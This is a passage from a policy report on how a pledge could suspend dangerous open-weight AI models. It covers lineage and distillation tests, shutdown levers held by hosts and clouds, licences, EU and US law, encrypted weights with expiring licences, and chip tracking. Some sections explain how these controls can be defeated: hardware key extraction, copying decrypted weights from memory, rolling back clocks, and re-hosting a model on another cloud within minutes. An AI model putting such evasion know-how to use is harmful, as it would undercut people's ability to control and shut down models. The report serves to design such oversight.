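In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot also confirmed it, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Dataconomy quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss".

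Cursor has since explained in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush adds in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the reinforcement learning conditions closely imitated Cursor's own editor.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base, Kimi K2.5. If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base had, or about nine times the Commission's one-third threshold. Composer 2 would therefore count as a new model under that threshold, but as a derivative of Kimi K2.5 under a descent rule. A pledge that named Kimi K2.5 would not cover Composer 2.

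Robinson said Composer 2's test results differed so much from Kimi's because of the extra training. After that much retraining, a defect in Kimi K2.5 might or might not remain in Composer 2, so it would be sensible to test for it. The same would apply to Composer 2.5, which, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built from the same weights.

Users discovered the connection because the name Kimi had leaked. A company that hid the name more carefully might have kept the origin secret, and signatories would then need a lineage test, which checks statistically whether one model came from another.

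### Testing descent when the weights are available

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers. Two developers who train separately start with different random numbers, and training on the same data doesn't make the individual weights match. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. So if the weights of two models closely match, position by position, one model very probably came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor.

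Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test with exact error rates. A model's layers consist of many hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, units tend to pair with units in the same position (unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2), while in independent models the pairing is random. The test then computes a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement between positions if the models were independent.

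The researchers applied the test to 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the related pairs that included Llama 2, the p-values were too small for the computer to store. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, so the test could still detect Llemma's descent after further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's own.

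To look for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four tests at four stages of training, one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, at 0.027, and chance alone would produce about one. Related pairs give far smaller p-values, so a pledge can set a much stricter cutoff than 0.05 and miss almost no related models.

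This test requires both models to have the same design, and it can miss a deliberately disguised copy. The team therefore built a second test that compares how the units respond to text. It works across different designs and despite the disguises they tried, including retraining layers from scratch. Its error rates aren't mathematically guaranteed, but on 141 independent pairs its results were spread as evenly as real p-values would be. It can also find parts that two models share. For instance, it showed that some of the weights in StripedHyena, a model with an unusual design, probably came from Mistral 7B.

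The first test also confirmed that Miqu, a closed Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, was related to Llama 2, so Miqu had an open-weight ancestor.

Both tests can show that two models are related, but not which, if either, was derived from the other. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same original model produce related models, even though neither used the other's work. Applying a pledge that covers descendants of one fine-tuned model therefore also requires release dates, training records, or a comparison that includes the original.

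Checking a whole catalogue requires a faster method. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and they built a free tool to identify likely ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. It compares these samples with those of 37 well-known base models and reports a likely parent, or gives no answer if the evidence is weak.

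In a trial on 13 models with documented parents, the tool identified the right parent every time, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Both samples are small, and a tool with a false alarm rate of nearly 3% would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 107 comparisons. At that rate, a host that scanned 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag almost 300.

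The tool can read quantized GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 with its parent, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But at 4 bits and below, rounding changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, and the tool can't distinguish the two. It also labelled one very light fine-tune a quantized copy. A pledge that treats quantized copies and light fine-tunes differently would therefore be hard to enforce.

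It also failed to find a match for SOLAR, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and it can't read certain compressed formats.

### Finding what went into a merge

Merges leave an arithmetical trace. If somebody averages several models, each weight in the result is approximately a weighted sum of the parents' weights in the same position:

merged weight ≈ a₁ × (parent 1) + a₂ × (parent 2) + …, where the shares a₁, a₂, … add up to 1

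Ordinary regression can recover each parent's share of a merged model, because there are hundreds of thousands of sampled weight positions and only a few unknown shares. The parents are nearly identical because they come from the same base, so the calculation first subtracts the base and uses only what each fine-tune changed. The published shares for Monarch-7B's three parents were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the weights.

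Their tool still did not certify Monarch as a merge, because two of the parents were almost alike and the merging method had added noise. It also needs a list of possible parents. When the real parent was missing from the list, the regression spread the shares over more distant ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of likely source models and keeps the rate of false attributions below a chosen level. This method would suit merges with several parents.

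Drafters could exclude merges that take only a small share of their weights from a covered model, for example below 5%. Even a small share might carry over the behaviour that prompted the suspension, so the exclusion should also require the merge to pass the relevant test.

### Testing descent from answers alone

For a closed product such as Composer 2, outsiders see only the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. They give the suspect and its possible parent the same random snippets of text and record the first token with which each model continues. The similarity is:

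μ = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers compute μ for a set of control models that can't be the parent. They report descent only if the suspected parent agrees with the model being tested more often than every control does, by a margin too large to be chance.

The test used 3,000 prompts on two collections totaling more than 600 models and found 80% to 90% of the derived models. When it reported a parent, it was right 90% to 95% of the time. With more prompts, it found more derived models but also produced more false reports, because it began to pick up resemblances between models that weren't parent and child.

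The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls drawn at random, the share of correct reports fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, because otherwise the ordinary resemblance between medical models looks like descent. The researchers also warn that heavy retraining can erase the similarity, and they didn't test the method against people trying to hide a model's origin. Kimi K3 has 700 times as many parameters as their largest models, which had 4 billion.

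Newer methods are designed to rely less on particular answers. *Stemma* (2026) notes that the older signals can shift when a host changes the prompt or how it runs the model, and reports separating related from unrelated models more consistently across such changes.

Identifying a derived model's family is easier than identifying its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate parents for five of DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama. The documented base came first for one of the five and second for the other four. The models ranked above it were mostly close relatives, such as the chat version of the same base. That result would be enough for a pledge that covers a whole family, but not for one that covers a single version.

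A developer can make derived models easier to identify by planting a fingerprint before release. It trains the model to give an unusual, secret reply to a secret prompt, and later tries that prompt on a suspect product. This doesn't help with models already released, and Nikolić and colleagues caution that these fingerprints often don't survive ordinary customisation.

### Detecting distillation

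A weight comparison can't detect distillation, because the student may share no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such pairs as independent. Evidence of distillation has to come from the student's behaviour, and so far it is weaker than the evidence from comparing weights.

The most promising approach compares a suspect with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take text written by a possible teacher and measure how surprising each version finds it, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each token:

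score = surprise of the earlier version − surprise of the suspect

If one teacher's text is much more predictable to the later version of a model than to the earlier one, and other teachers' text less so, the later version probably trained on that teacher's answers. The researchers distilled 24 small models and tested the method on the 19 that had improved. It identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure did no better than guessing for one teacher and was always wrong for the other two.

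The method suits a suspension fairly well. Anyone can read the token probabilities of a suspected open-weight model, and the developer of a suspended closed model can still generate text for the test in private. But these experiments involved only one teacher, used in the last stage of training. Real developers often mix several teachers over several stages, and a company's first model may have no earlier version. When the researchers tested models released by other companies, DeepSeek's R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they present only as evidence of possible distillation.

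In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained distilled and independent models, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They identified every distilled model with a false alarm rate of 2%, but tested only one teacher and one kind of student. *TokenPrint* had less success with models already in circulation. It compared DeepSeek-V3's answers with those of 13 other models and couldn't separate the distilled students from Chinese companies' models in general (p = 0.13).

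A closed developer can also watermark its model's answers by slightly biasing the choice of words in a pattern that it can later look for in a student model trained on those answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 distilled models of 24 designs. With a cutoff of p = 0.001, its method caught 45% of them, while an earlier method caught 1.3%. With a cutoff of 0.05 and a single student design, it caught 96% to 100%, depending on the teacher model.

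The looser cutoff would be unfair in practice because it would flag about 50 of every 1,000 models that had never learned from the teacher. The strict cutoff would flag only about one, but it would miss more than half of the distilled models. Rawat and colleagues also cite work showing that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks. For now, these tests are a reasonable way to decide which models to examine under a pledge for a defect or a dangerous capability, but they are too weak to prove a breach.

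### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied the claim. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, people argued for days about whether 0.927 was high, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models, which are usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

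Signatories to a pledge can avoid much of this by choosing the tester, the test, the comparison models and the cutoff before any dispute arises. The tester would also need access to closed models, which companies guard closely. Instead of handing over full weights, each signatory could give an auditor fingerprints of its covered models to compare with any new product. The samples that modelDNA stores are small enough to deposit easily, at about 1.5 megabytes per model, but they include some real weights, so the auditor would have to keep them secure.

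Outsiders who suspect a product will usually have only its answers to go on, and one report in ten or twenty based on answers may be wrong even under good conditions. A fair rule would require the signatory to show the auditor the weights after such a report, and would base any finding of a breach on a comparison of the weights. If the signatory refused, the other signatories could treat the product as covered.

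## Stopping copies run by hosting companies

Few people own a machine that can run a large open-weight model, so most users depend on companies that supply the files, the servers or the app. These companies can stop copies that the model's developer can't.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can switch off | Speed | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Files, uploaders and download requests | New downloads from its own site | Minutes | Worldwide, or one at a time |
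| Host that sells access | Which model answers each request, and usually the request itself | Every copy it runs | Minutes | Wherever it has customers |
| Cloud that rents chips | The customer's account, chips and network traffic | The customer's machines | Minutes, once it knows which machines | Wherever it has data centres |
| App store | The app's publisher and its downloads by country | New installations | Hours to days | One at a time |

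### Repositories

A repository such as Hugging Face can close a model's page within minutes, which ends new downloads from that site but leaves existing copies running. The repository can also refuse exact re-uploads by comparing checksums, but staff would have to find quantized copies by name or with a lineage test.

Closing a model's download page disrupts some running services, because many programs download the weights again when they start on a new machine and fail if the page is gone. A company that relies on the model can avoid this by keeping its own copy, and most serious users probably do.

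Hugging Face is American, so US courts can give it orders, but many of the same models are also on ModelScope, which is run by the Chinese company Alibaba. People can also share weights through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. A file stays available as long as someone with a full copy stays online, and no company can delete it.

### Companies that sell access

A hosting company loads the weights itself, so it knows which model produces each answer and can withdraw that model from all its customers at once. No other intermediary has both this much knowledge of which models are running and this much control over them.

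Customers' private versions are harder to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, warns that the names of such versions may not reveal their origin. To identify them, a host would have to run a lineage test on the weights it stores for customers, and some contracts may forbid that.

The number of hosting companies that must join a pledge depends on how concentrated the business is. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) tracks the companies that answer requests on the OpenRouter marketplace. In August it listed 103, of which 82 had traffic. On 27 November the top four were DeepSeek with 16.7% of tokens, Tencent with 12.5%, DeepInfra with 7.8% and Wafer with 5.3%. Together they handled 42%, and the top fifteen 68%. These shares include closed models, since OpenAI and others also sell through the marketplace.

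The ranking is unstable. In one week, Tencent's share had fallen 34 percentage points from about 47%, while DeepSeek's had risen 13 points. A list of major hosts could therefore be badly out of date within days.

OpenRouter also misses most hosting. According to Activant Capital's *Inference Platforms* (2026), the American host Fireworks AI processes 13 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks wasn't among OpenRouter's top fifteen in November, so it handled less than 0.61 trillion a day there. More than 95% of its traffic therefore came from outside OpenRouter, unless its total volume had fallen sharply since Activant's estimate early in the year. A drafter would need figures from the hosts to know how many signatures are enough.

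### Clouds that rent chips

A cloud company that rents out bare servers can see who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they send, but it normally can't see which model they have loaded. Once it has identified a customer, it can disconnect the machines in minutes, but the customer can then go to a competitor. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and five weeks later Parler was back online with another company. Somebody running a model has much less to rebuild and could return far sooner.

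Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that a US Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries. The department wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips abroad. The reported terms don't require anyone to record which models run on the chips, but a list of end users would help a cloud company find the right customer after receiving a suspension notice.

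### App stores

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country and leave it available in another. People who have already installed the app can usually keep using it, and everyone else can use the model's website. Removal hardly affects people who write software. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such a tool doesn't require a phone app because it sends requests to a server or a local copy.

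### What past removals stopped

Microsoft's WizardLM team published its WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024 and took them down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Users who had downloaded the weights put them back on Hugging Face, which the Apache 2.0 licence allowed for the largest model. Commercial hosts were still selling access to that model in 2025.

In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a public explanation. Programs that downloaded the weights from that page stopped working until their users changed the address. A mirror soon appeared on the same site.

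Hugging Face has also restricted a model against its developer's wishes. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Copies remained available through the Internet Archive and BitTorrent.

On 20 March 2023, about two weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked publicly, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a page that held a script for downloading them. GitHub removed the page the next day, but it could not remove the copies on BitTorrent. By July, Björkegren notes, Meta had changed course and released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download.

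Under US copyright law, an uploader can answer a takedown notice with a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. A developer that published its model under a permissive licence would have no honest basis for sending a notice, because the uploader has permission to share the files.

In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, but kept it available to software developers through its paid service. The downloadable weights also stayed online.

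Governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's own service. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Microsoft had started offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud on 29 January. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

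Both regulators were worried about personal data going to China. A copy on Microsoft's servers largely avoids that problem, so leaving it running did little to undermine their decisions. If they had been worried about what the model could do, moving it to another company's servers would not have addressed their concern.

Other governments have restricted use only by their own staff. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an annual US defence bill ordered the company's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

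In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a single letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence for giving any foreign person access to either model, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By contrast, to stop hosts from running a popular open-weight model, a government would have to write to dozens of them in several countries, and private copies would still run.

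### What a licence can do

A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and share the model. Its only termination clause ends the patent permission of any user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent. The developer can publish its next model on stricter terms, but it can't withdraw permission from people who already hold this one.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids a list of harmful uses, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for separate permission. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model. However, a hospital that follows the terms keeps its permission even if Meta later decides that the model is dangerous, because that decision isn't a breach by the hospital.

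A developer that wants to be able to withdraw permission from everyone would need a licence clause that suspends the licence whenever the developer issues a safety notice. The clause would have to be in place before release, since people who downloaded the model on earlier terms would keep those terms. Large hosts would probably obey a notice, because they have assets to lose and customers who ask about legal risk, but anonymous users could ignore it. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates during training. If it doesn't, the developer can rely only on contract, which binds the people who accepted the terms but may not bind someone who got the file from a friend.

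Some licences, including Google's terms for Gemma 3, reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google can exercise that right on its own servers but not on downloaded copies.

Some current licences, including Kimi K3's, require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and this is the most useful tool those licences offer. Moonshot could use each agreement to require the host to suspend the model by a deadline or face a penalty. This would bind the hosts that serve the most people, including those outside China, without changing the terms for researchers and small companies. Hosts below the licence's $20 million revenue limit could still take over the traffic, though they would need a lot of servers.

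### The EU's power to order a recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

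The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for compliance with the Act's ordinary duties, or for safety measures if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

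Publishing weights under an open licence relieves a provider of some paperwork, but this relief doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations of training compute. With 104 billion parameters active for each token, Kimi K3 would cross that line if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

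The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

Withdrawal makes sense for published weights, because Moonshot could delete its pages, close its own service to Europeans and end its agreements with large hosts. A recall is much harder. Moonshot could publish a warning and write to the users it knows, but it could not retrieve or disable a copy in a hospital's server room. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to justify a fine for failing to do something impossible. A realistic recall order would list steps within the provider's power. Özcan and colleagues observe that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises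 how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release and encourages safeguards and documentation beforehand.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. A European host that sells access to an unmodified Kimi K3 isn't the model's provider, so the Commission can't use the article to order it to stop. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk within at most 15 working days. This power covers a chatbot built on the model. Both powers apply less clearly to a host that sells only raw access, which makes its signature on a pledge more valuable.

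### American proposals on Chinese open-weight models

The White House framework for reviewing new models does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials have looked for other ways to limit Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered several in 2025, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed new regulation blocked all of these proposals. Kimi K3 revived the discussion in July 2026.

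The table also lists proposals from Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

| Proposal | Whom it would affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order making hosts liable | American companies that host Chinese models | Dropped in 2025; under discussion again by September 2026 |
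| Adding more Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Exports to those developers | No listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| Treasury sanctions | Dealings with sanctioned developers | Raised in July 2026; none by 18 November |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | American companies that use them | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies, and companies selling them software built on Chinese models | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
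| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Pentagon | Proposed; not law in mid-October 2026 |

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, as of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate version. Zhou notes that the Senate text names ten companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

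Only the liability order directly targets hosts. It would probably have a large effect on business customers. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, so it would lose those models if the providers dropped them. Criminals, however, could switch to foreign hosts. Amodei makes this point against a general ban in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, arguing that dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

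Experience with Z.ai suggests that an Entity List designation wouldn't cut off American access, although Axios's sources expected it to. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. The list controls what people may export to a company and doesn't by itself stop them from downloading its published files. Sanctions could go further, because if the Treasury banned dealings with Moonshot, large American hosts probably couldn't sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires.

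Constitutional law limits what the government could order a repository to delete. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads might be unlawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases. A rule against selling access to a running model looks easier to defend because it would regulate a commercial service and leave the files available.

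### A clause for hosts

In the meantime, a pledge can bind hosts by contract. The following clause uses "covered model" for whatever models and derivatives the pledge defines.

> Each host named in Annex A will keep a current list of the covered models it runs, including customers' private versions. Within four hours of receiving a suspension notice from the independent body, the host will stop all output from those models, in every country, except for the essential services named in Annex B. While the notice is in force, the host will not give anyone a copy of the weights. A party that rents out chips will forbid its customers to sell access to a covered model during a suspension. Within 24 hours of learning that a customer has done so, it will disconnect that customer. A marketplace named in Annex A will stop passing requests for covered models to any host, including hosts that are not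 parties. A notice lapses after 14 days unless the independent body renews it.

An independent body issues the notice because developers of closed models would otherwise be asking hosts to remove their competitors' products. Even with an independent body, the arrangement might need government approval under competition law.

Hosts also need a reason to sign. Demand for open-weight models would surge during a suspension, so a host would lose the most money when the clause took effect. The pledge's signatories could compensate hosts from a common fund. Signatories that sell their closed models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google could also require those companies to accept the clause as part of their contracts.

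If Tencent refuses to join, the clause doesn't bind it, though paragraph 5 would cut off customers who reach it through OpenRouter, if OpenRouter has signed. A cautious American company might not then open an account with Tencent directly, but an attacker would. If Tencent served the model from rented chips outside China, the owner of that data centre could be a party under paragraph 4. If Tencent used its own machines in China, only the Chinese government could force it to stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them, so a request from another government might succeed if the danger also threatened China.

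The refusal also shows why the clause names specific hosts instead of taking effect once hosts with a certain market share have joined. If it had required agreement from hosts with 70% of OpenRouter's traffic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu could have blocked it in late November, when they together handled almost 33%, and Tencent could have blocked it alone a week earlier.

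Suppose a customer rents a server with eight B300 chips and loads Kimi K3. If the customer sells access, it has to advertise, so the cloud company can find out and disconnect it under paragraph 4. If the customer uses the model privately, the cloud company sees only that the server is busy and the bill is paid. The cloud company could require everyone who rents a server that large to declare what they run, which would give it grounds to disconnect anyone it caught lying. Honest customers would comply, but the company would rarely have evidence against the others unless it could inspect the workload or the chips reported what they were running.

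A customer who gets caught can move the model to another cloud company. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and Hyperstack took only 11 minutes to start the model. A customer who already had a second account could therefore be running it again in little more than half an hour, so paragraph 4 depends on the main cloud companies sharing the names of customers they disconnect, as far as privacy law allows.

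## Stopping copies on machines their users control

No host or cloud company can disconnect a model that somebody runs on their own computer. If the owner won't switch it off, something in the model's files or the hardware has to stop it. Developers of closed models can include a lock that stops the model when they install it at a customer's site. For published weights, the remaining options are chips designed not to run them, limits on how many chips people may keep without inspection, and laws against having the files.

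### Weights that run only with permission

A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's data centre can encrypt the weights, which makes the files useless without a key. The difficulty is letting the customer's machines use the key without letting the customer's staff copy it. Confidential computing, a feature of recent server processors and of Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100, protects part of a machine's memory from its own administrators. A locked model would start up like this:

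1. The developer delivers the encrypted weights.
2. When the server starts, its processor and AI chips produce a report of the software they have loaded. They sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version with no way to export the weights.
4. The key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected memory can open.
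5. The customer's server decrypts the weights inside that memory and begins answering requests.

To suspend the model, the developer stops issuing keys. A server that is already running has its key, however, so the software also needs an expiring licence. It erases the key unless a fresh permission arrives in time. If a customer blocks the developer's messages:

longest time to stop = time to decide + length of the licence

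A one-hour licence stops the model quickly but makes the customer depend on the developer's network, where a two-hour fault could take down a hospital's records system. A better arrangement is an ordinary stop message, which works in minutes on connected machines, backed by a licence of about a week in case somebody blocks the message.

Google sells Gemini to data centres without an internet connection, and these need another method. Somebody can carry in a new licence file every month, but the owner might set the server's clock back to make an old licence last longer. A licence for a fixed number of tokens doesn't depend on the clock, but it requires hardware with a counter that nobody can reset. A hospital that uses 10 million tokens a day would need a licence for 300 million each month. It could save unused tokens for use during a suspension, so the allowance has to be fairly close to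 its normal use.

Online activation without secure hardware is much weaker. The program needs the developer's permission each time it starts, but the decrypted weights are then held in ordinary memory, where a competent administrator can copy them. Enthusiasts have removed similar checks from video games for decades. In 2024, some copied the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones and browsers, from Chrome and posted them online.

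Secure hardware can't fully protect a model from the machine's owner either. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000, they read secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. They showed that these keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A hostile government might try this, but a bank is unlikely to try it on a model it licensed, because it would risk a lawsuit and its reputation.

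Developers can't add any of this to weights that are already public. Moonshot could encrypt a new copy of Kimi K3, but the files people have downloaded would still load in any suitable program. Free software such as llama.cpp doesn't check whether the developer permits a model to run. If a later version did, users could keep the old one or delete the check.

A pledge can still use these locks for the signatories' own models. It could set a maximum licence length for every new installation, and each signatory could note in its list of installed copies which older ones it can't disable remotely.

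### Chips that report or limit what they run

A chip could enforce a suspension of published weights if it detected covered models and blocked them from running. The designs available in 2026 mostly address an easier problem, finding out which country a chip is in, because the US government wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China.

The most promising method times a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives:

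greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer, so the owner of a chip in Shenzhen can't make it appear to be in Frankfurt without stealing the chip's key.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared signal timing with other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Only signal timing and in-person inspections met all their criteria, which included accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did, though the researchers think signal timing has serious limitations too. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner,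 2026) includes an interview with one of them.

Nvidia already has software that uses its chips' confidential-computing features to indicate which country they are in, and customers choose whether to install it (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). In May 2026 the company launched a related service that monitors the health and integrity of a customer's chips (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026), but a smuggler would not install either one.

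The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy it, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill.

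Chip makers have given mixed signals about whether they could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

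Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a group with ties to China. The problem is worse for a suspension pledge, because a chip that is where it should be can still run any model.

Recognising the model is harder. A chip could compare a checksum of the weights it loads with a list of known copies, but a newly quantised copy would have a different checksum and get through. A lineage test could catch that copy, but somebody would have to build it into every chip, keep its list of models current and stop owners from disguising the weights before loading them.

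Hardware is more useful for showing what an honest company runs. The signed report that releases a key to a closed model can also include a checksum of the weights. A cloud customer could regularly send such reports to an auditor to show that it was running a permitted model, and the auditor could investigate large servers that sent none. Auditors might be able to do this for a few thousand data centres, but not for millions of homes.

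A blunter design makes a chip stop or slow down unless its owner installs a new licence every few weeks. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no "kill switch" and shouldn't have one. An expired licence would stop or slow a hospital's scan-reading software as well as Kimi K3 if both ran on the same chip. Anyone who stole the key used to sign the licences could keep prohibited machines running.

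According to a 2024 estimate, on-chip controls secure enough to withstand a capable government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, saw little progress in the following year and still expected two to five more years, which means late 2027 at the earliest. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or retrofit old ones. Owners can decline a software update, and the chips already in use will keep working for years. A pledge signed now therefore shouldn't depend on on-chip controls.

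### A limit on chips outside monitored sites

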